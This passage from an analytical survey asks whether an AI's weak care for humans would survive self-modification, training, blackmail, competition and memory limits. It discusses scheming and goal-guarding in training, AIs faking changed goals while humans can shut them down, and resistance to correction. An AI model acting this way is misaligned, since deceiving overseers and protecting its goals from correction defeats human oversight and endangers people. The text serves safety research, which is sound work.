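Preferences can mention times without causing this problem. A person who wants pancakes at breakfast and soup at dinner can rank whole days by one standard and shop for both meals in the morning. The problem starts when the standard itself changes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of people who eat without restraint when hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when less hungry. The paper uses such cases to criticize the picture of an intelligent agent as a machine with one overriding goal, and argues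 that truly intelligent AI would have to be just as flexible.

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between AI safety researchers, makes a related distinction between two kinds of system. The first capably pursues the same goal in every context. The second can pursue goals just as capably, but the context determines which ones it pursues, if any.

The context that matters most for a weak value is the one in which the AI rewrites itself. Suppose that care for humans (K) affects an AI's choices when it deals with people, but not when it tidies its code. While tidying, it would delete K for the smallest gain in speed. The goal of making paperclips (P) is probably safer, because an AI with that goal is likely to consider paperclips whatever it is doing. An AI with shifting preferences could still protect K by planning ahead while K was active, as a dieter who has just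 eaten throws out the biscuits. But that depends on whether it has the opportunity to edit itself at that time.

An agent's reason to keep its goals also depends on how far ahead it looks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses the example of a robot that only has to fetch coffee, and so has a reason to survive until it has done so. Its reason to keep its goals would end then too.

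A commenter on the timing problem argued that only extremely short-sighted agents would be careless with their goals, since a change now could spoil even the next step, but gave an exception that is less reassuring for K. In it, an agent wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans only two steps ahead, getting materials and then making paperclips. If killing would not yield extra paperclips in the second step, the agent can drop the rule against it during the first and lose nothing within its plan, even though killing might become useful in a third step. Care for humans might affect only one decision, so the agent has a reason to keep it only if its plans extend to that decision.

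### Carlsmith's conditions for goal-guarding

In self-modification the agent chooses its own edits, whereas in training a developer's algorithm changes the model. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined why a model might try to score well in training in order to keep its goals. He called the usual account the classic goal-guarding story. Including its prerequisites, it needs five things to be true:

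1. The model understands that it is an AI in training.
2. It has a goal that extends beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity over which training scores it.
3. That goal will do better if future agents share it and have power.
4. If the model scores well, the goals that come out of training will be close enough to its present ones for it to want them promoted.
5. Those goals will later gain enough power, with enough probability, to make the strategy worthwhile.

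Carlsmith finds the third condition plausible. The model does not have to think of the future agents as itself, as long as they work for the same results. He has more doubts about the fourth condition. In its strict version, a model's goals stop changing once it is trying to score well, because training then needs to improve only its skills.

To test this, Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. A machine adjusts the altruist's brain after every brick to reinforce good stacking. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would probably come to love well-stacked bricks and feel revulsion at crooked ones, because skills, habits and values are hard to separate.

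The researcher Katja Grace pointed out to him a further difficulty: if a wish for paperclips and a wish for staples would both motivate a model to score well, training would not favour either, and the goal could drift from one to the other. K is more exposed to such drift than P, because losing K would barely change the score. P gives the model its main reason to score well, so replacing it with something that gave no such reason would lower the score.

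The looser version of the fourth condition allows a model's goals to change somewhat. In Carlsmith's example, a model that wants paperclips becomes one that wants blue paperclips. The original model would still rather see this successor gain power than most other agents, even though the successor will spend resources on paint. By the same reasoning, a model with an ε of one billionth could regard training as a success if P came through intact and K disappeared, because it would have lost only about a billionth of what it wanted. Goal-guarding can therefore preserve a model's main goal while failing to preserve its care for humans.

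Current language models appear to meet the first condition, since they can describe how developers train models like them. The second is harder to judge. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) described models as treating each turn of a conversation as a new problem and rebuilding their objectives from the latest prompt. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looked inside models for a state with the properties that the philosopher Michael Bratman attributed to goals. It found that models maintain a task goal by repeatedly rereading the task, working out how far they have got and selecting the next operation, rather than by forming the goal once and carrying it forward. Whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal must be a single state that persists.

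This evidence concerns goals that a model gets from a prompt. Training could also build a value into a model's parameters, where it would be present in every conversation without a prompt. Some models have resisted changes to their preferences in experiments, which suggests that they met something like the second and third conditions in those experiments. It is still unknown whether models will meet the fourth and fifth, because that depends on what further training does to their goals and how much power developers later give them.

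## When an agent has reason to change its own goals

Even an agent that judges every future by its present goals can sometimes do better by changing them. The proofs by Hibbard and by Everitt and colleagues assume that the world does not respond directly to the agent's goals. But a real system has to store its utility function somewhere, and others may be able to read it and respond to it.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) accepted that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions. In his talk on the paper, he described three such cases: a function that refers to itself, a function that takes a lot of storage, and a commitment to retaliate. He said all three arise because the function exists physically in the world. Bostrom listed four cases: social signaling, social preferences, preferences about one's own goals, and storage costs. Storage costs raise separate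 questions about agents with limited memory.

In each case, the agent might get the same benefit by keeping its goals and acting as if it had new ones. If so, it doesn't need to edit its goals, and K keeps its weight.

### Goals about goals

Omohundro's example of a self-referring goal is a utility function that rewards the total time for which the agent's stored utility function has the value zero. The agent does best by overwriting the stored function with zero. Omohundro thought this was an obscure design that nobody would want to build. Bostrom gives a more familiar example, an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. Behaving compassionately would not satisfy this goal, because the agent wants to have the motive itself. People do something similar when they decide to have a child partly because they want to become someone who loves that child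 for its own sake.

Such a preference could protect K or destroy it. For example, the AI might have another term, with a weight of 10⁻⁷, that it satisfies only while it cares about humans. If ε is 10⁻⁹, the AI would then give up about a hundred times as much as before to avoid deleting K. It would keep K even if K never affected a decision. But if the term instead rewarded single-minded devotion to paperclips, the AI would delete K, because the term's weight is larger than K's. The protective term is also a weak value, so an edit worth more than a ten-millionth of the AI's resources could remove both it and K.

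### Care as a condition of staying switched on

An AI may need to signal good intentions when people will leave it running only if they expect it to treat them well later. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cares only about paperclips and expects its programmers to turn it off. It considers promising to give weight to their welfare, but realizes that its future self would break the promise once it was safe, and that the programmers would probably see this too. It then rewrites its utility function to give the programmers' desires the same weight as paperclips, expecting to make more paperclips that way than if they turn it off. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity to its utility function and makes its code easier to read.

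Social preferences work differently because other people care about an agent's goals themselves, not only the behaviour those goals predict. Someone may want a friend who really likes them, even if an indifferent friend would act the same. If people feel this way about AI systems and can reward or punish them, an AI has a reason to care about people. But some developers might prefer an AI with no views of its own about human welfare, which could give it a reason not to care.

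An AI that already has a weak K can strengthen it with little loss if K is satiable. In the earlier example, the AI has an ε of 10⁻⁹ and already gives humans the trillionth of its resources that they need. Raising the weight to a thousandth doesn't change that amount. The higher weight matters only if protecting people turns out to need more than a billionth of the AI's resources, and even then the AI would give up at most about a thousandth. A 1 per cent chance that people switch it off has an expected loss of a hundredth, so the AI gains by adopting the stronger K if that removes the risk.

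A real change in goals can outlast the reason for it. Once the AI has the stronger K, it judges later edits by the new function, so goal-content integrity protects K's weight of a thousandth just as it once protected a weight of a billionth. In the story, the AGI eventually becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips but no longer wants to.

The original agent, however, would prefer the change to be temporary. Miller and colleagues consider two ways to achieve this. The agent might only pretend to change, which their AGI rejects because it would probably get caught. Or it might change and hide a mechanism that later restores the old utility function. Because its past self may have done this, the changed AGI uses considerable computing power to look for the mechanism. A third way, which is not in their paper, is to adopt a utility function that gives people a high weight only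 while they can switch the AI off.

So the change is likely to last only if people can check the AI's goals well enough to find such tricks. If they can see only its behaviour, the AI does just as well by pretending to care more while people hold power, and better afterwards, because it can stop pretending. Its care would then fall back to the original billionth, which in this example is still enough to keep people alive.

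An AI that doubts it could defeat humanity may cooperate for a long time without any such change. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that a lower chance of success also gives an AI less motive to start a conflict, because it lowers the expected utility of fighting relative to cooperating. This reason for good behaviour would apply equally to an AI with no K.

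### Payment, defeat and rehabilitation

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described systems that accept altered goals because they are in a weak position and expect refusing to be worse by their present goals. A very poor system might take payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed, and a criminal one might accept law-abiding terms in its utility function to avoid incarceration.

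What happens to a weak K depends on who sets the terms. Humans who defeated an AI could insist that it care about them more. Another AI might have no interest in K, and the loser would bargain mainly for P. Suppose the victor offers to leave the loser either 50 per cent of its resources without K or 49 per cent with K. The loser would take the 50 per cent, because an extra hundredth of P is worth ten million times as much to it as K. It would insist on K only if that meant giving up less than about a billionth of P.

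A marketer who can check every advertisement doesn't need to change the system's goals, because a contract is enough. A victor or a court, however, has reason to demand a real edit and to inspect it, because a system that only acts as if it had the new goals can stop doing so when it becomes strong again.

### People as hostages

An AI that visibly cares about people gives its rivals a way to threaten it. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, pointed out that if an AI infers what humans want, another system might threaten to violate those wants in whatever way is most effective, such as killing people. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, gave the same warning about an AI that contains a full description of human values, because that description identifies the worst outcome, which is the most effective threat.

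In one such case, with numbers that come from no published work, an AI controls nearly everything and has an ε of 10⁻⁹. A rival threatens to kill everyone unless the AI hands over 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources. Let extinction count as K = 0, and ignore the trillionth that keeping people alive takes. If the rival means it, the AI loses a billionth by refusing and half a billionth by complying, so it complies. Two more rivals then make the same demand, and the AI complies each time for the same reason. In total it loses 1.5 billionths, which is more than people's survival was worth to it.

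| Response | Expected loss from one threat | Expected loss from three threats |
|---|---|---|
| Keep K and pay | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Openly delete K beforehand | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Keep K and publicly commit to refusing | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Deleting K loses a billionth because the successor then lets everyone die. The bottom row assumes that each time there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival makes the threat anyway and carries it out. An AI that foresees three demands would rather delete K than give in to all of them, but it would prefer to commit to refusing, because the worst result of refusing is that everyone dies, and deletion makes that certain.

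Commitment loses this advantage if rivals can do something worse than kill people. If that fate scores K = 0 and extinction scores K = 0.5, deleting K now loses only half a billionth, while refusing loses a billionth whenever a rival follows through. If a rival is more likely than not to follow through, the AI does better to delete K and let people die, partly to spare them the worse fate.

The AGI in the story by Miller and colleagues protects itself by adding an enormous penalty for giving in to blackmail to its goals, and makes sure that potential blackmailers know about it. Such a penalty is hard to write because a threat can look much like hard bargaining. Baumann also warned that threateners might punish an agent for adopting a policy that hurts them by harming what the agent originally cared about, in this case people.

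An AI might get the same benefit without changing its goals. Baumann noted that an agent using updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy and then follows it, needs no self-modification. It would refuse every threat because that is the best policy, even when giving in would look better in a particular case. The rival would still have to believe that the agent would refuse, and an agent that decides case by case needs some way to commit itself to refusing.

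In Omohundro's retaliation case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, the agent also deters rivals by changing its goals. It adds a term that values revenge on anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself, and shows them the term. A threat alone might not convince them, because revenge would gain the agent nothing once the harm was done. The term protects K if it targets those who kill people, but if it targets anyone who tries to switch the AI off, the agent may take revenge on the people K is meant to protect. With a weight of one thousandth, the term would outweigh K by a factor of a million.

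### Decoy goals

An AI may also be able to move the threat away from people by adding a "surrogate goal", which is meant to be the target of threats in place of its original goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann's 2017 post named it. Baumann's example is the goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the AI minds the sphere as much as it minds people dying, a rival can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill people. The AI might still give in, but nobody would die if it refused.

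Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, thought it would fail because the AI would delete the decoy from its successor's goals, since anyone who made the sphere would do so only because the AI minds it. Baumann replied that the AI could also care about keeping its modified function, which makes the decoy depend on a goal about goals. Yudkowsky's objection applies less to K, because people can die whether or not an AI cares about them.

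The decoy also has to be about as attractive a target as the original goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identified private information as an obstacle, since in most settings one side or the other doesn't know exactly how attractive the different threats are. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni warned that AIs or the humans involved might lock in other commitments incompatible with such arrangements.

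Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested decoys in agents built on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending money on advertisements against the user's business, and an equally costly threat to burn money. The agent was supposed to respond to both in the same way. Instructing the model to do this worked much worse than further training or a three-step procedure. The model is first prompted to check whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model is prompted to rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and then a third prompt, which doesn't mention the decoy, is used to get a response.

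The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. It shows how an agent can act as if it had a goal, since the whole system treats burnt money as a serious loss even though the model that decides whether to give in is never told that the threat was to burn money. But as Oesterheld and colleagues stress, a decoy works only if the threatener trusts that the agent will respond this way.

### Real changes under blackmail

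Miller and colleagues argue that changing U can itself be part of the behaviour that is best by U, even though it might seem that an agent could always adopt the best behaviour and leave U alone. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions. Unless the agent adopts the function the villain wants, the villain will shoot it and then destroy everything it values. Pretending to adopt that function would fail because the scanner would show that the agent still had U.

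Miller and colleagues expect most real cases of an AI changing its utility function to meet three conditions. The AI expects the change to serve its old function better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its function. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would probably keep its goals, because it would not have to worry about how others treated it. Miller and colleagues present the cases where an AI has reason to change its goals as counterexamples to a strong version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, one meant to hold in any environment.

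A weak value is especially easy to remove by blackmail. A villain could make the AI stop caring about people by credibly threatening slightly more than a billionth of its resources, while making it stop caring about paperclips would require threatening nearly everything it has. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI which changes its function could add a rule against any later change that would be worse according to the original function. That rule would protect a strong goal, but it would still allow a change that deleted K and saved two billionths of the AI's resources.

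### Competition between AIs

Miller and colleagues make a more sweeping claim about a hypothetical case of extreme competition, in which many AIs need the same limited resources to survive, have the same technology and do not coordinate. Any AI that falls slightly behind the others dies. Each can give a fraction p of the weight in its utility function to goals that influence others in its favour, such as never betraying an ally. If others can see p and reward a higher p, every AI has to keep raising p until almost nothing remains of its original goals. The survivors might converge on nearly the same utility function.

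The January 2020 preprint stated without qualification that an AI in this environment would abandon almost all of its original function. The published version adds "under certain plausible conditions" and describes convergence as only possible, because AIs might agree to limit p, or different functions might do best in different places.

A small satiable value could last longer in such a contest than the main goal. Suppose the goal of influencing others has weight p and, like P, rises in proportion to spending, while the original function U has weight 1−p. Once p passes one half, the AI spends nothing on P, because the same resources do more for the goal of influencing others. K still gets its share until p reaches about 99.9 per cent, because with an ε of 10⁻⁹ and an s of 10⁻¹², each unit spent on people adds a thousand times as much to U as a unit spent on P. But this depends on s staying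 low, which a close race makes unlikely.

The argument also holds only if rivals can see an AI's weights. If they see only its behaviour, the AI can compete as hard as the others without changing its goals, and act on them again if the competition ends. If the weights are visible, K might even become an advantage, provided that humans or other powerful agents prefer allies that care about people. AIs might also agree to merge their goals, and what happens to K would then depend on the terms.

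### Evidence about distant agents

In a footnote, Bostrom describes a reason to change goals that does not depend on anyone observing the agent. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Such an agent might believe that similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe and treat its own choices as evidence of theirs. It might then adopt the goal of helping them, because doing so would be evidence that they had adopted the goal of helping it.

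This would not obviously help humans, since the agents most similar to an AI are probably other AIs. It could help them if the AI cared slightly about all creatures, anywhere, that had built an AI. Sparing its own makers would then be evidence that similar AIs were sparing theirs. Suppose that the AI gives each such civilization a weight of 10⁻¹⁵, and that sparing one takes 10⁻¹² of its resources. The weight of its own makers alone is a thousand times too small to justify sparing them. But if the AI believes that a million others will choose as it does, and gives no weight to the resources they use, sparing its makers is worth 10⁻⁹ to it, a thousand times more than the resources it gives up.

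Bostrom noted that the agent could get an equivalent result without editing its goals, by choosing at each moment to act as if it had the altruistic goal. Human survival would then depend on the AI's beliefs about distant agents. If it later concluded that those agents did not exist, or that its choices were not evidence of what they would choose, its own care for people would again be too weak to save them.

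## The cost of storing and consulting a minor value

Storing a utility function and applying it to decisions both take resources that an AI could otherwise use for its main goal. Bostrom's exception for storage covers both. If the resources needed are large compared with the chance that part of a utility function will ever make a difference, the agent "may trash that part". Omohundro thought this case "probably not so likely", since deleting part of the function is useful only if it takes up significant storage.

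Bostrom's sentence compares a cost with a chance and leaves out how much is at stake. The following rule adds the stakes. It is an illustration based on his sentence, and he did not write it himself. The agent drops K if

c > p·ε·Δ.

Here c is the utility the agent loses by carrying K, p is the chance that K ever changes a decision, Δ is how much the changed decision would raise K on its scale from 0 to 1, and ε is, as before, K's weight. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that carrying K will someday determine whether humanity survives. Then p is 0.01 and Δ is 1, so an AI with an ε of 10⁻⁹ would accept a c of up to 10⁻¹¹ to carry K. With the same p and Δ, it would accept a c of almost 0.01 to carry its main goal.

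### How much memory the AI has

Suppose that K takes 10¹⁶ bits, which is about 156 kilobytes for each of eight billion people. Suppose also that K is certain to matter and that everything it measures will then be at stake, so p and Δ are both 1. With an ε of 10⁻⁹, K is worth a billionth to the AI. Finally, assume that if the AI gives up a share of its memory, it loses the same share of value.

| Total memory | Loss from carrying K (c) | Value of K (p·ε·Δ) | Result |
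|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ bits | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁹ | The AI drops K |
| 10²⁵ bits | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | Break-even |
| 10³⁰ bits | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | The AI keeps K |

With 10³⁰ bits, the AI would keep K unless the chance that K would ever matter fell below one in 100,000. With 10¹⁸ bits, K would have to shrink to 125 megabytes, a ten-millionth of its size, to be worth keeping.

K is therefore in most danger early on, when the AI has little memory. Omohundro pointed out that an improvement in efficiency takes effort once and then brings benefits for as long as the system runs, so an AI gains most by making such improvements soon. An AI that deletes K to save space may never restore it, even when it later has 10³⁰ bits and could store K easily, because it would then judge the change only by P, and restoring K would do nothing for P.

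An AI that plans far ahead would give less weight to the memory K uses early on, because K takes up 1 per cent of its memory only until the AI expands. If the AI stays small for a month and K slows it down by 1 per cent, it loses about seven hours. Greenblatt put the loss from a whole month's delay at well under a billionth, so a seven-hour delay would lose it less than 10⁻¹¹, and K is worth at least a hundred times that. The AI would therefore delete K at this stage only if it planned over a short period or was in a race so close that a few hours could decide the winner.

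The figure of 10¹⁶ bits may also be much too high. Most of those bits would be knowledge about people, and an AI that has to predict people or trade with them needs that knowledge for P as well. K could be a short instruction that refers to it. All of the storage counts against K only when the AI has no other use for knowing about people, perhaps after it has taken over, and by then it probably has plenty of memory. The assumption that 1 per cent of memory is worth 1 per cent of value also overstates the loss, since an AI that gave up some memory would give up its least useful contents first.

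### What an unused value is worth

K may go unused for years before it matters. Bostrom notes that formal models measure the value of information by how much it improves an agent's best decisions. By this measure, information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing, but no information has negative value if it is free to keep, and the same is true of an unused K.

The AI cannot restore K after deleting it, so it may do better to wait if it will soon know more. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that K will matter, which gives K an expected value of 10⁻¹¹. The AI would have to store K for two years and would lose 8 × 10⁻¹² in each. The total loss of 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ is more than K is worth, so an AI that compared only these two figures would delete K. But if the AI will learn after one year whether K is going to matter, it can store K for that year and then delete it if K will not matter.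 The expected loss falls to about 8.1 × 10⁻¹², which is less than K is worth, so keeping K for the first year is worthwhile.

Sometimes an agent has no further use for an ability. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An AI might likewise stop needing K. Once it had permanently set Earth aside and could no longer affect people, p would be zero and it could delete K without loss. But it might be wrong about p. If it believed its decision about Earth was final, deleted K, and later found a use for Earth's matter, it would have no reason left to spare the planet.

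### The cost of consulting K

An AI stores a minor value that concerns people only once, but each time it consults that value it has to work out how its options would affect people. Bostrom observed that an agent may not really have a motive unless the motive is integrated with its decision processes, which takes processing power. So an AI can keep the whole value in memory and still not act on it.

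Suppose an AI makes 10²⁰ decisions and K matters in only one of them. If consulting K loses the AI 10⁻²⁵ each time, consulting it in every decision loses 10⁻⁵, which is ten thousand times K's value of 10⁻⁹. The AI would do better to store K and ignore it, and better still to check quickly whether each decision could affect people and consult K only if it could. If the check takes a millionth of the effort of consulting K, running it every time loses only 10⁻¹¹. Even a check that missed one relevant decision in ten would be worthwhile, because it would lose only a tenth of K's value.

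A mathematical theory of decisions under such limits gives a more gradual picture. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, described an agent that starts from habit. Without thinking, it would choose each option x with probability p₀(x). Thinking changes these probabilities to

p(x) ∝ p₀(x)·e^(βU(x)).

These probabilities maximize expected utility minus a penalty for processing information. The penalty is (1/β) times the sum of p(x)·log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over all options, so it grows as the agent moves further from its habits. The parameter β measures how much processing the agent can do. As β grows without limit, the agent always picks the best option, and at zero it follows habit.

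Ortega and Braun borrowed from physics the idea of penalizing the use of information. Pushing a loose gas molecule into one part of a box takes work in proportion to the number of bits of information that this fixes. They argued that any real agent is a physical system, so its thinking must take work in a similar way.

Their formula shows how a weak value affects the choice between the two factory sites, one clean and one harmful, that are equally good for P. Suppose for simplicity that everything K measures depends on the choice, so the sites differ in utility by ε = 10⁻⁹, and that the AI has no habit of preferring either. The chance that it picks the clean site is then 1/(1+e^(−βε)). This is 50.025 per cent when β is 10⁶, 73 per cent when β is 10⁹, and 99.995 per cent when β is 10¹⁰.

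An AI with a β of 10⁶ would almost always pick a site that was better for P by just one part in ten thousand. The same AI can look perfectly rational about paperclips but choose almost at random where people are concerned. K noticeably affects its choices only once ε reaches about 1/β.

Such an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its habits, and a harmful habit would be as persistent as a good one. If training had left the agent with a 99 per cent tendency to build on clean sites, it would still do so 99 per cent of the time with a β of 10⁶, even though it would hardly consult K.

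*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) turned the theory into a search procedure. The agent draws plans at random, favouring those that its prior knowledge suggests are good, and stops at the first one it accepts. Its chance of accepting a plan depends on the plan's utility and on how much processing the agent can do. In a simulated choice among a million plans, more searching led to better plans, but with diminishing returns. A plan that kills everyone scores only a billionth less than one that is equally good for P and kills nobody. Unless the agent could search for a very long time, this difference would hardly change its chance of accepting the plan.

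### Why a limit can leave a value with nothing

An agent with limited capacity might give a small value no share of it, just as the smallest item gets no share in a well-known problem in information theory. That problem is about describing signals and doesn't directly cover agents, but *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) likens the trade-off between utility and processing cost to the rate–distortion curve, which relates the number of bits in a description to the error that remains.

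In the information-theory problem, a sender has to describe several independent, normally distributed quantities in a limited number of bits, with as little total squared error as possible. Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018), in *Analog-to-Digital Compression*, explain the best way to divide up the bits, which engineers often call reverse water-filling. A quantity with variance σ² gets

½·log₂(σ²/θ) bits if σ² is greater than θ, and none otherwise.

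The sender sets the water level, θ, so that the total number of bits used equals the number available. For example, three quantities might have variances of 4, 1 and 0.01, with a water level of 0.1.

| Variance | Bits | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.66 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Each extra bit cuts a quantity's remaining error to a quarter, so a bit reduces error most where the error is large. Even with no bits, the smallest quantity has only a tenth of the error that remains in each of the others. If the sender moved a tenth of a bit from the largest quantity to the smallest, the smallest one's error would fall by about 0.0013, but the largest one's would rise by about 0.015. The smallest quantity gets bits only once the total number of bits rises from 4.32 to more than 7.64. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) notes that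 when the sender has very few bits, only the quantity with the largest variance gets any.

Kipnis and colleagues add that the sender can weight errors by how much they matter, so that the least important part of the signal is dropped. By analogy, an agent's memory and attention correspond to the bits, and K corresponds to the bottom row of the table. The analogy is loose, because an agent wants good decisions and may not need an accurate description of everything it values. Taken literally, it is also less alarming than the table suggests. If K varied as much as P but had a billionth of the weight, K's contribution to utility would have about 10⁻¹⁸ of the variance of P's, and the agent would use about 30 bits on P before using any on K. Thirty bits is very little for a computer, although P might consist of a great many quantities that each needed 30.

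Neural networks have a similar cutoff. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French, and each layer has a limited number of dimensions for representing features. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) defined a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. They showed that a network with the lowest possible training error gives each feature capacity up to the point where a little more would reduce the error by only a fixed threshold, λ. An unimportant feature gets none if its first share of capacity would reduce the error by less than λ.

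In their toy model, the cutoff also depends on kurtosis, k, which is high when features are rarely active but strong when they are. If k is above 3, the network ignores a feature with importance v when (k−1)v/2 is less than λ, and gives it a whole dimension when v is greater than λ. If k is 11, for example, the network ignores features whose importance is below a fifth of λ, and makes those between a fifth of λ and λ share dimensions. Sharing works because rarely active features seldom interfere with each other. A value that seldom matters might therefore take up less room, which would lower c as well as p.

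*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied a toy network with 10,000 equally important and equally common features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks shrank some features almost to nothing. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width they represented all of them. Representing a feature causes interference, which falls as the network gets wider, while the error from discarding a feature is the same at any width. Similarly, in the pruning rule, more memory lowers c but leaves p·ε·Δ unchanged. When some features were more common than others, the network represented the rarest ones last as it got wider.

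### What real networks lose

In these experiments, the training or compression method determined what the network lost, and no agent decided to drop a value. Most of the losses were facts and features. The results are evidence of what happens to minor contents when space is short, but only indirect evidence of what a self-modifying AI would choose.

Some training methods continually penalize what a network stores. Weight decay, for instance, penalizes large weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that weight decay preserved a few strong components of each weight matrix and shrank the rest, while too heavy a penalty made all the components collapse.

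Backup copies can also squeeze out minor features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the number of features by up to half, with the largest losses in narrow networks. The paper suggests that features had to spread over several neurons to survive, which left room for fewer of them. An AI that stored several copies of P for safety might crowd out K in the same way.

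A self-modifying AI might build a smaller successor, perhaps to run many copies of it. The nearest existing technique is distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimated that a teacher with 1,024 dimensions used about 28,700 features, and that a student with 128 dimensions had room for only about 3,400 of them. On their account, the student loses the least important 88 per cent, and further training cannot recover them. Yet the student's internal states still showed whether a text was in French, about sports or about law almost as clearly as the teacher's did. A small successor would probably still have the concept of a human being, which is useful for many purposes, without necessarily caring about people. It might also have lost finer details of what people need.

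Developers also compress finished models by pruning, which removes weights, or by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) applied seven kinds of damage and compression to eight models. Within a model, short-answer tasks failed in much the same order whatever the method. The first to fail were usually those where the undamaged model had only slightly preferred the right answer to the best wrong one. Among facts, those with rare answers tended to be lost first. The pattern did not hold for long answers such as code. If values behave like facts, a concern for people that is only just strong enough to change a decision would be among the first to be lost, but Wang and Bagci did not test values.

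Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested something closer to a value, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The study covered 51 combinations of model and precision level, using models with up to about seven billion parameters. In nine of them, the model's writing quality held steady or improved while its refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. An AI that checked a compressed successor only for skill at making paperclips could likewise miss the loss of K.

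*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that three models, when stored at three bits per weight, gave stereotyped answers to 6 to 21 per cent of the test questions they had answered without bias at full precision. The paper suggests simulating the effects of compression while training a model to behave well, or briefly retraining it afterwards.

### Cheaper ways to keep K

An AI with little memory could move K to an archive instead of deleting it or keeping all of it in working memory. The archive would use slower storage that takes fewer resources per bit, and the AI would keep in working memory only an instruction to load K when a decision might affect people. If each bit in the archive took a hundred-millionth of the resources of a bit of working memory, the AI with 10¹⁸ bits would lose only 10⁻¹⁰ by storing K there, a tenth of what K is worth. The instruction would also have to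 load K before every self-modification. Otherwise the AI would judge the edit by P alone and delete the archive to free the space.

A fixed rule is smaller still. "Leave Earth and its sunlight alone" might take 10,000 bits once the AI had defined the terms, which is 10⁻¹⁴ of its memory, and following it would take very little computation. If the rule secured 90 per cent of what K measures, it would be worth 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. But an AI that deleted K and kept the rule only as a means would soon drop the rule too, since it does nothing for P. The AI would have to make the rule a terminal value, a crude version of K that scores 1 if the AI leaves Earth and its sunlight alone and 0 otherwise. Goal-content integrity would then protect the crude version along with its faults, such as keeping the AI from deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth.

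The AI could instead set aside a budget for people and give it to a subsystem that cares only about them. The main planner would then never need to consult K. In the running example, people need a trillionth of all resources. If the AI has 10³⁰ bits of memory, a trillionth is 10¹⁸ bits, enough to hold K a hundred times over. An AI with 10¹⁸ bits could set aside only a million, too few to hold K, so the subsystem would have to start with a crude rule and learn the rest later. A main planner left with only P would gain by taking the budget back. To prevent this, either the subsystem would have to be able to defend its budget, or the planner would need a small terminal value against taking it.

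## Dropping a value to simplify or to end internal conflict

An AI with plenty of memory might still delete K, its slight care for humans, because it wants its goals to be simpler or to conflict less. In *niceness is unnatural*, a 2022 essay on whether training could make an AI kind, Soares argued that reflection would probably destroy kindness in some such way. Yudkowsky and Soares later made a similar argument about curiosity. Whether the argument applies to K depends on whether the AI wants K for its own sake and on how it resolves conflicts between its goals.

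### Soares's argument

The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Training rewards an AI for its behaviour and leaves it with whatever drives happened to go along with reward. Nobody designed these drives to fit together, so they overlap and conflict.
2. Once the AI can examine itself, it notices the conflicts and inefficiencies and tries to remove them.
3. It could do this in many ways, and its choice depends on its own habits of reasoning, which also came from training.
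4. Small differences in those habits lead to large differences in the goals it ends up with.
5. An AI that starts out somewhat kind is therefore unlikely to stay kind in a way that people would recognize.

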